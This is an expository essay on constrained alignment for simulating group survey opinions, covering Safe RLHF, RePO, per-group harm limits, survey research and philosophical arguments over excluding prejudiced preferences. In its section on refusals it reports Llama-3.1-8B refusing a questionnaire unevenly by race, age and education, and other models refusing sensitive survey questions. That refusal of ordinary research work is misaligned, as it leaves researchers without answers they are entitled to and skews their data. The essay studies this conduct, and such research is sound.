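Now suppose the model gives each group its own output, but "yes" may make up no more than 10% of its answers across the population. Matching every group would make that share 14.5%, so the model must lower the groups' "yes" rates by 4.5 points on average. Which groups' rates it lowers depends on the objective.

To minimise the largest total variation, the model lowers every group by the same amount, because lowering one by less would mean lowering another by more. The outputs are 0.5% for A, 10.5% for B and 55.5% for C.

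Minimising the average forward KL gives a different answer. The slope of kl(h, s) with respect to s is (s − h)/(s(1 − s)). A group's population share multiplies both its misfit and its contribution to the cap, so it cancels. At the optimum, the ratio

(h − s) / ( s(1 − s) )

is the same for every group, here about 0.60. The product s(1 − s) is largest near 50%, so the biggest reduction falls on C, and A loses less than 2 points.

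| Objective under the 10% cap | A | B | C | Largest forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *No cap* | *5%* | *15%* | *60%* | *0* |
| Smallest maximum total variation | 0.5% | 10.5% | 55.5% | 0.071 (A) |
| Smallest maximum forward KL | 2.1% | 9.5% | 51.4% | 0.015 (all three) |
| Smallest average forward KL | 3.2% | 9.7% | 45.2% | 0.044 (C) |
| Smallest average reverse KL | 3.0% | 9.5% | 47.0% | 0.034 (C) |

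Both worst-group objectives preserve C's majority, which both averages reverse. Taking the same 4.5 points from every group removes nine tenths of the "yes" answers in A but less than a tenth of those in C. A, the least prejudiced group, has almost no harmful answers, so the cut nearly eliminates its dissenting minority.

Average total variation doesn't determine the outputs. The model could make the whole reduction in C, lowering it to 15%, or leave C unchanged and lower A to zero and B to 10%. The average misfit is 4.5 points either way.

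The population cap leaves the worst-group objective with a useful training signal, unlike the limit on each group's output. Under maximum forward KL, all three groups end at 0.015 nats, so an error for any of them would raise the maximum. But the cap barely restricts the model's answers for a small group. If C were 1% of the population, with A at 55% and B at 44%, matching every group exactly would give an average objection rate of 9.95%. The model could then object to the neighbour 60% of the time whenever the prompt named C and still meet the 10% cap.

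### Safe RLHF and an average limit on harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) started the main body of work on training under harm limits with *Safe RLHF*. They had crowdworkers rank pairs of replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and mark a reply as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They used these labels to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, with positive values for harmful replies and negative values for safe ones.

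Dai and colleagues first write the goal as a limit on every reply, whose cost must not exceed zero. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, they replace it with a limit on the average cost. Training then solves

min_θ max_{ν ≥ 0} [ −(average reward) + ν · (average cost + d) ],

where d sets how strict the limit is and ν is an adjustable penalty, called a Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm raises ν while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. Three rounds of this training on Alpaca-7B, a small open model, reduced the share of harmful replies on the test prompts from 53.08% to 2.45%, as judged by crowdworkers, and human raters also found the final model more helpful. Seven fixed penalties all gave a worse balance of helpfulness and harmlessness than the adjustable one.

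In terms of the survey problem, this caps the average, not each output. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this weakness "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. If one reply has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, so the model passes even though the second reply is unsafe. Similarly, low rates in A and B can keep the population average under the cap even when C's rate is 60%.

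The RePO method replaces the cost with max(cost, 0), so very safe replies cannot offset unsafe ones. The table gives the percentage of replies judged safe.

| Model and judge | Before | Safe RLHF | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, cost model | 44.0 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| Alpaca-7B, GPT-4 | 23.7 | 51.2 | 72.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, cost model | 41.6 | 76.7 | 91.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPT-4 | 22.0 | 45.9 | 68.6 |

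GPT-4's judgments are better evidence than the cost model's, because the cost model also supplied the training signal. By GPT-4's judgments, RePO is clearly safer than Safe RLHF, but more than a quarter of its replies are still unsafe. Including a limit on every reply in the training objective therefore does not guarantee that every reply from the trained model will be safe.

Peng and colleagues also explain why the usual multiplier method probably fails for strict limits. The method relies on Slater's condition, which requires some permitted output to fall strictly below the limit. On the neighbour question, a 20% limit meets this condition because the model could say "yes" 10% of the time. A limit of zero doesn't meet it because no probability is below zero. The penalty would then have to grow forever. RePO instead uses a penalty that only increases, up to a maximum.

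### Limits on more than the average

Other methods change what the limit covers. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) allows several safety requirements, each with its own multiplier. The best model again reweights a reference model by an exponential factor, which now contains the reward plus a weighted sum of the safety scores. The method can therefore calculate the multipliers from saved scores and then train the model only once, which avoids alternating updates that are often unstable. It could include one requirement for each targeted group, such as immigrants or women.

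*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model, so that rare but severe harms count even when the average cost is low. It reports better harmlessness than Safe RLHF, with competitive helpfulness. Comparing whole distributions adds nothing for a yes/no question, because the probability of "yes" already determines the distribution of costs. It could matter if the designer gave "strongly object" a higher cost than "somewhat object".

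A sample of outputs may also satisfy a limit by luck, so *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) requires the limit to hold with a stated probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model replies.

A worst-group objective with a limit on each group's output would have to adjust group weights and penalties at the same time:

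min_θ max_{λ, ν ≥ 0} Σ_g λ_g KL(p_g‖q_g) + Σ_g ν_g ( q_g(H) − t ),

where the group weights λ_g add to one. For C, they work against each other. At the 20% limit, a small increase in "yes" lowers C's forward KL at a rate of 2.5, so the penalty must equal 2.5 times C's weight to hold the output there. As C's weight rises from a third towards one, its penalty has to rise from 0.83 to 2.5. If the penalty lags behind, the output goes over the limit. Alternating updates of this kind can oscillate, and *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes a modified update to make the final model converge. Using excess divergence would at least stop C's weight from growing once C had reached its limit.

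Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, come closest to setting a limit for each question and group. They warn that limits on the average can create disparities between inputs or users, so they give every training example its own limit and multiplier. In tests on small language models, including one on refusing unsafe requests, this reduced the largest violations while mostly preserving performance. When a limit conflicts too strongly with the main objective, the method can relax it by an amount u, with a penalty proportional to u².

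For opinions, that relaxation would favour the groups the limit was meant to restrain, because the method loosens the limit more for groups whose answers are more prejudiced. If the penalty for relaxation is 10u² and the model minimises forward KL, the limit for C rises from 20% to about 28%, while A and B need no relaxation.

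## How current models answer for groups that report prejudice

Real surveys contain gaps as wide as the one between groups A and C. In 2019 the Pew Research Center asked people in 34 countries whether society should accept homosexuality. In Sweden 94% said it should, as did 72% in the United States and 7% in Nigeria. Gaps can also be large within a country, as in South Korea, where 79% of adults under 30 said yes, compared with 23% of those aged 50 or over.

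Members of most groups also disagree with one another. In the same survey, 58% of US Republicans and 85% of Democrats gave the accepting answer, so a model that always gave the rejecting answer for a Republican would be wrong about most of them. Targets can go out of date. In the General Social Survey, the share of non-Black adults who would oppose a close relative marrying a Black person fell from 63% in 1990 to 14% in 2016. The World Values Survey comes closest to the neighbour example. Its respondents see a list of groups that includes immigrants and people of a different race, and pick those they would not like to have as neighbours.

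### People understate prejudice to interviewers

People partly adjust their answers to such questions to suit the interviewer. A list experiment estimates how much those answers understate their real views. Half the respondents see three harmless items and say how many make them angry, but not which ones. The other half do the same with those three items plus a sensitive one. The difference between the two average counts estimates the share of people who are angry about the sensitive item, without anyone having to admit it.

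Kuklinski, Cobb and Gilens applied this method to a 1991 US survey, with a Black family moving in next door as the sensitive item. White southerners' average count was 1.95 without the item and 2.37 with it, so about 42% of them were angry about it. Coffman, Coffman and Ericson later surveyed more than 2,500 Americans online and found them 67% more likely to disapprove of an openly gay manager when asked through a list than when asked directly. However, Blair, Coppock and Moor reviewed 30 years of list experiments and found that direct questions typically understate sensitive attitudes by less than 10 percentage points, and by close to zero on some topics.

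List experiments can't easily correct the targets for small groups, because the other items on the list add noise. If the counts have a standard deviation of 0.8, the estimate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points with 1,000 respondents and 23 with 50.

Even a modest correction for underreporting would change the best output under a worst-group objective. Suppose groups A, B and C each understate their objections to the neighbour by 5 points, so that the true rates are 10%, 20% and 65%. The best shared output under forward KL then rises from 29.7% to 35.8% "yes". A model trained on the uncorrected shares matches what people tell interviewers, which may be the right target for simulating a survey but not for measuring prejudice.

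### Simulated respondents lean further towards the acceptable answer

Models asked to play survey respondents tend to shift their answers toward what is socially desirable, as people do, but further. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) compared models with 5,441 respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies, a survey of US voters. They created the same number of artificial respondents, each with eight traits such as race, party and church attendance. Three models then answered ten questions as each artificial respondent, on topics including refugees, gay marriage, gender roles and racial diversity.

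For nine of the questions, the researchers marked one answer, or one end of the scale, as socially desirable. They calculated a desirability gap, which ranges from −1 to 1. For questions with unordered options, the gap is the model's share of desirable answers minus the human share. For questions with ordered options, it is the difference between the model's average answer and the human average, divided by the length of the scale. A positive gap means the model's answers are more socially desirable than people's.

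All three models had a positive average gap. GPT-4.1-mini's gap was widest on racial diversity, at 0.43. The researchers tried to reduce the gap by changing the prompt. In one version, they asked what "this respondent" would think instead of what "you" think. In a fuller rewording, they also made some questions and answer options more neutral. They also tried adding a preamble that asked for sincerity and promised not to judge the answers, as interviewers do with people.

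| | Average gap | Average size of gap, ignoring sign | Change in size: third person only | Change: full rewording | Change: "no judgement" preamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.224 | 0.314 | −0.064 | −0.065 | −0.043 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.117 | 0.178 | +0.029 | +0.043 | +0.020 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.187 | 0.198 | −0.043 | −0.050 | +0.065 |

The third-person question helped two of the three models, and both improvements were statistically reliable across questions, but it removed only about a fifth of the gap. The preamble made GPT-4.1-mini reliably worse, perhaps because any mention of sincerity or judgement leads to safer answers, although the study did not test this.

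The gap could reflect left-leaning opinions as well as social desirability, because the desirable answer to each of the nine questions was also the more left-leaning one. The question about drug addiction is a cleaner test because left and right hardly differ on it, and GPT-4.1-mini's gap there was still 0.30. Models don't always lean toward the desirable answer, though, since Llama-3.1-70B supported gay marriage less often than real respondents did, with a gap of −0.17.

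A model may also give the same view whoever it is answering for. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested three models by having them answer for 100 real participants in the World Values Survey. One participant, a man born in the 1970s with a middle level of education, agreed that university matters more for a boy than for a girl, but the model's answer for him was that he strongly disagreed. When the researchers asked models to generate arguments from the standpoint of people with different traits, the arguments all supported the same side on half of the questions.

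Safety training may not explain these fixed views. Whatever the respondent's background, the models' answers consistently supported the government's right to use video surveillance in public places, and a limit on harmful answers would be unlikely to favour that position.

### Refusals that depend on who is answering

A model can also decline to answer, and may do so more often for some groups than for others. In *Behavioral Coherence*, Sharma, Mampally and colleagues (2025) had models complete a questionnaire about the stigma women feel after an abortion for each of 627 invented women, whose traits followed the proportions in a real clinic sample. Only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused outright, doing so at least once in three attempts for 107 of the women (17%).

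| Trait | Percentage of women for whom the model refused at least once |
|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | White 8.1, Hispanic 13.1, Black 17.6, Asian or Pacific Islander 25.0, other 75.0 |
| Education | some college 4.2, college degree 17.3, high school 34.8, less than high school 61.2 |
| Religiosity | somewhat religious 7.8, not at all 24.0, very religious 42.6 |
| Age | 19–24 6.6, 25–29 14.7, 30–39 15.2, 40 or over 34.2, 15–18 60.0 |

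Some refusals for the youngest women mentioned that the respondent was a minor, which is an understandable reason. No similar reason explains the difference by race, though only 40 women were in the "other" category. Refusals also varied between runs, and the model refused in all three runs for only 17 women.

The questionnaire measured stigma, not prejudice, but the same uneven refusals would distort a survey about prejudice. Suppose a model would answer "yes" for group C 60% of the time but refuses in half of those cases. A researcher who discards the refusals would have 30 "yes" answers for every 40 "no" answers, so group C would appear to object to the neighbour 43% of the time. Researchers need to report refusals separately for each group because the remaining answers would not reveal this error.

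### Exaggerated hostility between groups

Some models make the opposite error and overstate how far apart groups are. Grief-Albert and colleagues measured the total variation between the simulated answers of six US groups, such as Republicans, Protestants and very liberal people, and compared it with the distances between the groups' real answers. Instruction-tuned models put the groups about twice as far apart as they really are, while the base versions of the same models put them about 70% as far apart. The base models also better reproduced which groups are close to each other. All the questions were about economics, so the doubling may not carry over to questions about race or gender.

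Feelings towards other groups may be harder still to simulate. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) describes 2024 research in which respondents simulated with GPT-3.5 overstated partisan and racial affective polarisation about sevenfold. Affective polarisation is how much more warmly people feel towards their own side than towards the other. The suggested explanation is that giving the model a demographic identity amplifies stereotypes. GPT-3.5 is old, but newer models have related problems.

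Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, studied how hostility changes after people learn about an issue. They used data from a 2019 event where 526 US voters discussed policy and received balanced briefing materials. Before and after the event, the voters rated statements about the other party's supporters, such as that they are not thinking clearly, on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers gave models the voters' traits and the same briefing.

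| | Change in hostility to the other party |
|---|---|
| Real voters | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |

GPT-5.1's answers became more hostile whether it played Democrats, Republicans or independents. The comparison with the voters is not quite even, because they had also talked to each other, while the models only read a text. But that difference can't explain why the hostility in GPT-5.1's answers fell by 0.75 when the briefing covered pasta, gardening and chess instead of politics. This irrelevant text changed GPT-5.1's answers more than the whole event changed the voters', and the political text made the model's answers more hostile instead of less.

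The abortion study found a similar error in models' answers, this time involving race. In the real clinic sample, Black women worried less than white women about other people's judgement, but four of the five models that Sharma and colleagues analysed gave Black women higher worry scores. A model can therefore get the direction of a group difference wrong, and a worst-group objective that relied on the model's own estimates of group opinion would repeat that mistake.

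### How post-training tilts a model towards one group

Models acquire many of these habits during post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested how much the mix of opinions in the training data matters. They chose OpinionQA questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, have different majority answers. They built 11 training sets, in which the share of examples giving the first group's answer ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

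Researchers put three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters through five sequences of training methods, then counted how often each trained model matched each of two groups' majority answers. On questions that the training data covered, every sequence amplified the data's imbalance between the groups. For example, when 70% of the training answers came from one group, the trained model matched that group more than 70% of the time. The imbalance also carried over to other questions, but less strongly.

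We should expect some amplification when a model always gives its most probable answer, because it then gives an answer with 70% probability 100% of the time. But Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they used the full answer distributions. Having the model reason before it answered reduced the amplification but did not remove the tilt.

Another round of supervised fine-tuning, which trains directly on example answers, removed the tilt if the new data contained a roughly even mix, while DPO on an even mix left the models close to where they started. Training on group shares with forward KL resembles supervised fine-tuning more than DPO, so it may also correct an inherited tilt. The experiment's questions were not specifically about prejudice, and it used no real developer's data, but it shows that a model can come to underrepresent a group's answers even if nobody marked them as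 harmful.

### Raters disagree about what is harmful

Much post-training relies on people's judgements of which replies are harmful, and those judgements also vary by group. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. A model without safety filtering wrote replies to prompts about gender, and each person rated five of these replies for toxicity, stereotypical bias, sensitivity, emotional awareness and helpfulness on a five-point scale.

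Men rated the replies as 18% less toxic and 20.9% less stereotypically biased than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating rather than the rating itself. Toxicity ratings did not differ significantly by politics or ethnicity. People within each group also disagreed a good deal. Their agreement on toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 across groups, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

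If the same difference held for survey answers, a harm limit based on women's labels would cover more answers than one based on men's. A designer who marks answers as harmful would then be choosing between groups before training starts.

Ali and colleagues also trained separate models on each group's ratings, using seven base systems and equal amounts of data. Models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives', or on white participants' instead of Black participants', raised emotional awareness by about 5 points. GPT-4o-mini supplied these scores. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but if its scoring is closer to some groups' standards than to others', models trained on those groups' ratings will look better.

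How training handled disagreement among raters affected toxicity more than which group the ratings came from. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with the untrained models, while training on the majority rating reduced it by 0.158. That difference of 0.084 is more than twice the 0.035 difference between models trained on women's ratings and those trained on men's.

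### Telling a harm limit from ignorance and stereotype

*Survey Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that language models poorly replicate people's answers to questions about racism, such as whether slavery and discrimination have made it hard for Black people to leave the lower class. It attributes this to either safeguards or biases in the models. These causes call for different remedies and affect the answers differently. The table shows how each would change the rate of "yes" in the neighbour example.

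| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 5% | 15% | 60% |
| Limit of 20% on each group's output | 5% | 15% | 20% |
| Same penalty on harmful answers for every group | 0.9% | 2.9% | 20% |
| Ignorance of the differences between groups | 14.5% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Stereotype that exaggerates the differences | 1% | 12.5% | 90% |

A low figure for group C could result from a limit, a penalty or ignorance, so the figures for less prejudiced groups are more informative. Group A's figure would be correct under a limit, too low under a penalty and too high under ignorance. A figure for C that is too high suggests stereotyping, because limiting harmful answers would not by itself make a group look more prejudiced than it is.

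By this test, the doubled distances between groups and GPT-5.1's growing hostility don't look like effects of a harm limit. The answers about race and refugees in the study by Chapala and colleagues fit the effects of a penalty better. On both questions, GPT-4.1-mini leaned towards the desirable answer for every demographic subgroup. If it had simply not known the subgroups' views, it should have made some of them look more prejudiced than they are. However, a general left-wing lean would produce the same pattern.

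Comparing a model's answers with the probabilities behind them gives more direct evidence. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) gave 26 models survey questions from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They selected 29 questions on subjects that safety training often targets, including acceptance of LGBTQ+ people, domestic violence and gender equality. Instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of these, compared with 12.4% of harmless questions.

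When a model refused a question, the researchers looked at the probabilities it had assigned to the answer options. They scored each distribution by how close its average answer was to the country's real average, with 1 as a perfect match. Refused questions scored 0.718, and answered questions scored 0.690. The refused distributions were also closer to the human ones in shape, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.259 against 0.320. So in many cases the models' probabilities gave a reasonable estimate of public opinion even when the models refused to answer.

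Zahraei and colleagues sorted the 29 questions by how often models refused and how accurate they were when they answered. On 11 questions, models refused often but were fairly accurate when they answered. Questions about LGBTQ+ people fitted this pattern and had the highest refusal rate, 42%. On nine others, mostly about gender equality, models rarely refused but answered wrongly. Models did well on the remaining nine. The first pattern looks like the effect of a harm limit, and the second looks like a lack of information.

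Both labels are uncertain. The refused questions differed from the answered ones and may have been easier to predict. The advantage in average score also disappeared when the researchers widened the set of sensitive questions to 222. Safety training can also affect answers without causing refusals. If it rewards egalitarian answers, it changes the option probabilities themselves, as a penalty on harmful answers does. The model would then readily give wrong answers to questions about gender equality, and these errors would look like a lack of knowledge even though training had caused them.

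Comparing a model before and after safety training can help settle this, but existing results are mixed. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on a Taiwanese election survey with and without the effects of safety training. Removing those effects did not raise any model's overall accuracy. On the most sensitive question, about Taiwan's independence, one model became more accurate and another less accurate. Safety training therefore can't be the general explanation for poor simulation, although it may still matter for particular questions.

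A fair comparison also needs control questions on subjects that nobody considers harmful, with answer shares and gaps between groups similar to those for the questions about prejudice. *SimBench* found that instruction-tuned models are generally more accurate than base models where people agree, and less accurate where they disagree. A tuned model may therefore do badly on a question about prejudice only because opinion on it is split.

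The most useful experiment would ask the base and tuned versions of one model both a question about prejudice and a harmless one. Each version would first answer as a member of group C, then estimate the group's answer shares. Suppose the tuned model estimates that 60% of C would object to the neighbour, but answers "yes" only 20% of the time as a member. If it shows no such gap on the harmless question, and the base model shows none on either question, safety training is the likely cause. If the tuned model's estimate is also wrong, and the base model's is no better, it is more likely that the model lacks information about the group. Developers need to know which explanation holds before per-group training, because forward KL raises C's "yes" rate in both cases, and in the first case that would remove a safeguard.

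## Whether prejudiced views belong in the target

Whether per-group training should override a safeguard that keeps group C's "yes" rate low depends on whether objections to the neighbour belong in the target. Some people would keep these objections because they are part of public opinion, some would remove them because they are hostile to others, and some would decide based on what the model is for.

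### The case for keeping the full distribution

People who want to reduce prejudice have good reason to want accurate figures for it. Suppose a housing charity uses simulated residents to plan a campaign against discrimination. In a town of 1,000 people with the same groups as the neighbour example, 145 people object to the neighbour, and 60 of them belong to group C. A model with a 20% limit on each group's output would show 105 objectors, only 20 of them in C, so the charity might concentrate on the wrong group. The limit could also hide the campaign's success. If objections in C fell from 60% to 30%, models trained on surveys from before and after the campaign would both output "yes" 20% of the time for C.

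Defenders of fidelity also object that a limit treats groups unequally, since a 20% limit leaves A and B unchanged but reverses C's majority answer. One reply draws on Ronald Dworkin, who in The New York Review of Books in 1976 distinguished a right to *equal treatment*, meaning the same share of some benefit or burden as everyone else, from a right to *treatment as an equal*, meaning the same concern and respect. If one child is dying of a disease that only makes another uncomfortable, a parent who flips a coin for the last dose of medicine gives them equal chances but not equal concern. By this standard, a limit can change C's answers more than A's without wronging C's members, provided that the same rule applies to everyone. The objection is much stronger if the designer marks hostility towards immigrants as harmful but not hostility towards, say, evangelical Christians, because the rule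 itself would then favour some groups over others.

Imitating a group's opinions accurately also has dangers. Meister and colleagues warn that people could spread misinformation, change users' opinions or reinforce stereotypes with models that imitate demographic groups. A model accurate enough to help the charity could also help its opponents write hostile messages that appeal to group C.

### Arguments for leaving prejudice out

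The philosophical case for excluding prejudiced views comes from debates about preference utilitarianism, which judges a policy by how well it satisfies everyone's preferences, added together. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes how AI researchers have borrowed this idea, citing a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to argue that an AI system serving many people should maximise a weighted sum of their utility functions. Harsanyi himself, however, thought that some preferences should be left out of the sum.

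In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977), Harsanyi first replaces people's actual preferences with the ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully in a calm state of mind. This would remove an objection to the neighbour based on a false belief about crime. He then excludes preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even when they survive full information. He argues that moral obligations rest on goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt another out of malice. A hostile person remains a member of the moral community, "but not with his whole personality". Designers can't use this rule alone to decide which survey answers to mark as harmful, because an answer doesn't show whether malice or a mistaken belief lies behind it.

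Dworkin looks instead at what a preference is about. A *personal* preference concerns a person's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, and an *external* preference concerns what other people should get. In one of his examples, citizens who are not ill want scarce medicine to go to a white patient even though a black patient needs it more. If officials count those wishes, the black patient loses because of other people's contempt. Dworkin argues that a white student's wish for only white classmates also usually depends on contempt for the other race, even though it looks personal. Wanting to avoid a neighbour is a close parallel, since it looks personal because it concerns one's own street. He thinks nobody can separate the personal and external parts of such preferences where prejudice is widespread.

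The legal scholar Chang (2000) reviews the replies in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*. H. L. A. Hart argued that ignoring external preferences undercounts the people who hold them. Dworkin later answered with the case of a Nazi who wants Jews' preferences to count for less. He argued that utilitarians cannot be neutral towards the Nazi's theory, because they believe that everyone's preferences count equally. Chang doubts that counting the Nazi's preference would strictly contradict utilitarianism, since a utilitarian can reject a theory while still counting its supporters' wishes. He still favours excluding such preferences, partly because the best policy would otherwise depend on how popular an unjust view was.

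Michael Winger, a lawyer, raised another problem in a letter responding to Dworkin's article. He pointed out that arguments for welfare programmes and charity also depend on external preferences. The same problem arises with survey data. When Pew asked whether society should accept homosexuality, both answers concerned how other people live, so Dworkin's rule would remove both, along with the answers to most political questions. A list of harmful answers needs a narrower test. Chang mentions one from C. Edwin Baker, who would exclude external preferences only when they deny people's equal worth.

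Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, considers where in a decision the exclusion should happen. An output filter blocks certain results however many people want them, as most legal rights do. An input filter leaves certain preferences out of the count. Goodin prefers input filters because giving official weight to a degrading preference is disrespectful even if no harmful policy follows.

In training, a harm limit is an output filter, while deleting harmful answers from the target and rescaling the rest is an input filter. The difference matters when all groups share one output. Under a worst-group objective with a 20% limit, C's objections still raise the model's "yes" rate to 20%, above the population's 14.5%, whereas with an input filter they have no influence.

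A penalty is weaker than either filter. Chang argues that even if hostile preferences were discounted, a large enough majority would still outweigh its victims. Similarly, the penalty that lowers C's "yes" rate from 60% to 20% would lower the rate only to 94% in a group where 99% object.

### Counting a preference and reproducing an opinion

Harsanyi and Dworkin were writing about decisions that help some people and hurt others. A simulated survey that reports C's 60% does not by itself hurt the neighbour. Dworkin considers a policy that disadvantages the victims of prejudice unfair unless the same disadvantage would be justified without the prejudice. Officials can't apply that test without data on how much prejudice there is.

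His argument applies again when a simulation informs a decision. Suppose a letting company uses simulated tenants to predict which applicants the neighbours would like, then chooses the most popular. Applicants of another race would lose flats because of other people's contempt. Dworkin describes similar reasoning about a segregated law school in Texas. Its officials could have argued, without being prejudiced themselves, that alumni would give less money if the school admitted a black student. A 20% harm limit would not fix the letting company's model, which would still count some prejudice against the applicant. The company would have to stop using neighbours' racial preferences.

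An assistant that answers in its own voice is closer to the cases these philosophers had in mind. Its designer does combine people's opinions, and the result affects what every user hears, including users of the race in question. If the assistant matched the population and each answer were independent, a user who asked ten times would have a 79% chance of hearing the objection at least once. The user loses no material opportunity but still hears contempt. So the case for exclusion applies fairly well to assistants, though not to surveys.

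*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) argues for aligning AI with principles chosen in advance rather than with observed preferences. One of its examples is transitivity, the principle that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z should prefer X to Z. A method can guarantee transitive results by skipping any comparison whose answer already follows from earlier ones. But people agree on transitivity far more readily than on which opinions are harmful.

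### Different rules for different uses

These differences favour reproducing prejudiced views faithfully in research tools and limiting them in assistants. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) similarly says that on highly contested subjects a model should neither express its own opinion nor mirror the population's. It says a neutral answer is often safer, as a refusal sometimes is. It adds that too many refusals make a system less useful, and that apparently neutral wording can hide a bias.

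Personal assistants complicate this division, because a user from group C may want one that shares their outlook. *Personalisation within bounds* (2023) proposes three tiers of restrictions and requirements that let users adapt a model only within limits set by governments and providers. Under this scheme, the assistant could adopt the user's tone and interests without endorsing the objection to the neighbour.

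Close personalisation may also slow changes of mind. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a society in which everyone has a personal assistant. At each step, the user's values move a fraction w of the way towards the values that suit current conditions, and a fraction α of the way towards the assistant's picture of the user. That picture moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user's present values. If conditions change at a steady speed v, and we ignore noise and the influence of other people, the equations imply that the user lags behind by

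(v/w)(1 + α/λ).

With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, the lag is five times what it would be without the assistant. The model is too simple to predict how real users would behave, but it shows how an assistant that kept answering as group C did in an old survey could hold back someone who was giving up a prejudice.

A rule that depends on how a model is used also needs enforcement, because anyone with access to a group-conditioned research model can turn it into a chatbot by changing the prompt. Developers would have to restrict access or apply the harm limit whenever the public uses the model.

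### Reporting a view without voicing it

One model could serve both purposes if it described opinions without adopting them. When asked about group C, it would report that 60% object to the neighbour. It would keep to the harm limit when asked for its own view or told to answer as a member of C. The reported percentages could then match the survey exactly, and the 0.38 nats of misfit that a 20% limit imposes on C would affect only the answers subject to the limit. Goodin suggests something similar for legislatures, where rules of debate could bar openly racist arguments while members' votes still reflected their constituents' wishes.

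Meister and colleagues provided early evidence that language models can describe a group's opinions. In 2024 they tested five models on OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and a new set of questions about which books people would like to read. The table gives the average total variation from each group's real answers, so lower is better.

| | Stated percentages | 30 answers written in a row | Option-token probabilities |
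|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not reported |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Anthropic Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not reported |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |
| *Equal-probability guess* | *0.363* | | |

Written answers were 9% to 44% less accurate than stated percentages, partly because there were only 30 answers. Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the gap either. Meister and colleagues told models how often a biased coin landed heads and asked them to simulate a flip. The models could state the right percentage, but their option-token probabilities were badly wrong.

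The stated percentages were still far from accurate. On the OpinionQA and book questions, GPT-4's average error was 0.204, compared with 0.250 for crowdworkers who guessed the groups' answers. Meister and colleagues consider the crowdworkers a weak standard, because people are known to misjudge the opinions of their political opponents. An error of 0.2 on the neighbour question would mean reporting C's 60% as 40% or 80%, so the model should quote a real survey where one exists.

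Later tests mostly support this. *BehaviorBench* found that most general-purpose models state distributions more accurately than they simulate them. Models built to predict behaviour tended to show the reverse, and one, Centaur-70B, ranked second at simulating and last at stating. Grief-Albert and colleagues likewise found that post-trained models were better at estimating a population's answers, and base models were better at imitating them. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title.

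However, this gap is not a dependable safeguard, because researchers are working to close it. *Sample What You Say* (2026) trains models with reinforcement learning on batches of sampled answers. The method rewards answers that appear too rarely in a batch and penalises those that appear too often, because giving every answer the same score would not teach the model which ones to produce more often. This substantially reduced the total variation from target distributions that the model had not seen in training. A model that states 60% for group C could learn in the same way to voice the objection 60% of the time, unless its developer deliberately kept a limit.

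*Speak vs. Know*, by Liu and colleagues, instead adjusts a model's stated distribution so that its most likely answer matches the one the model would actually give. This helps someone who wants to know how the model will behave. But if a safeguard makes the model answer "no" for C, the adjusted distribution would also rank "no" highest and hide the group's real majority.

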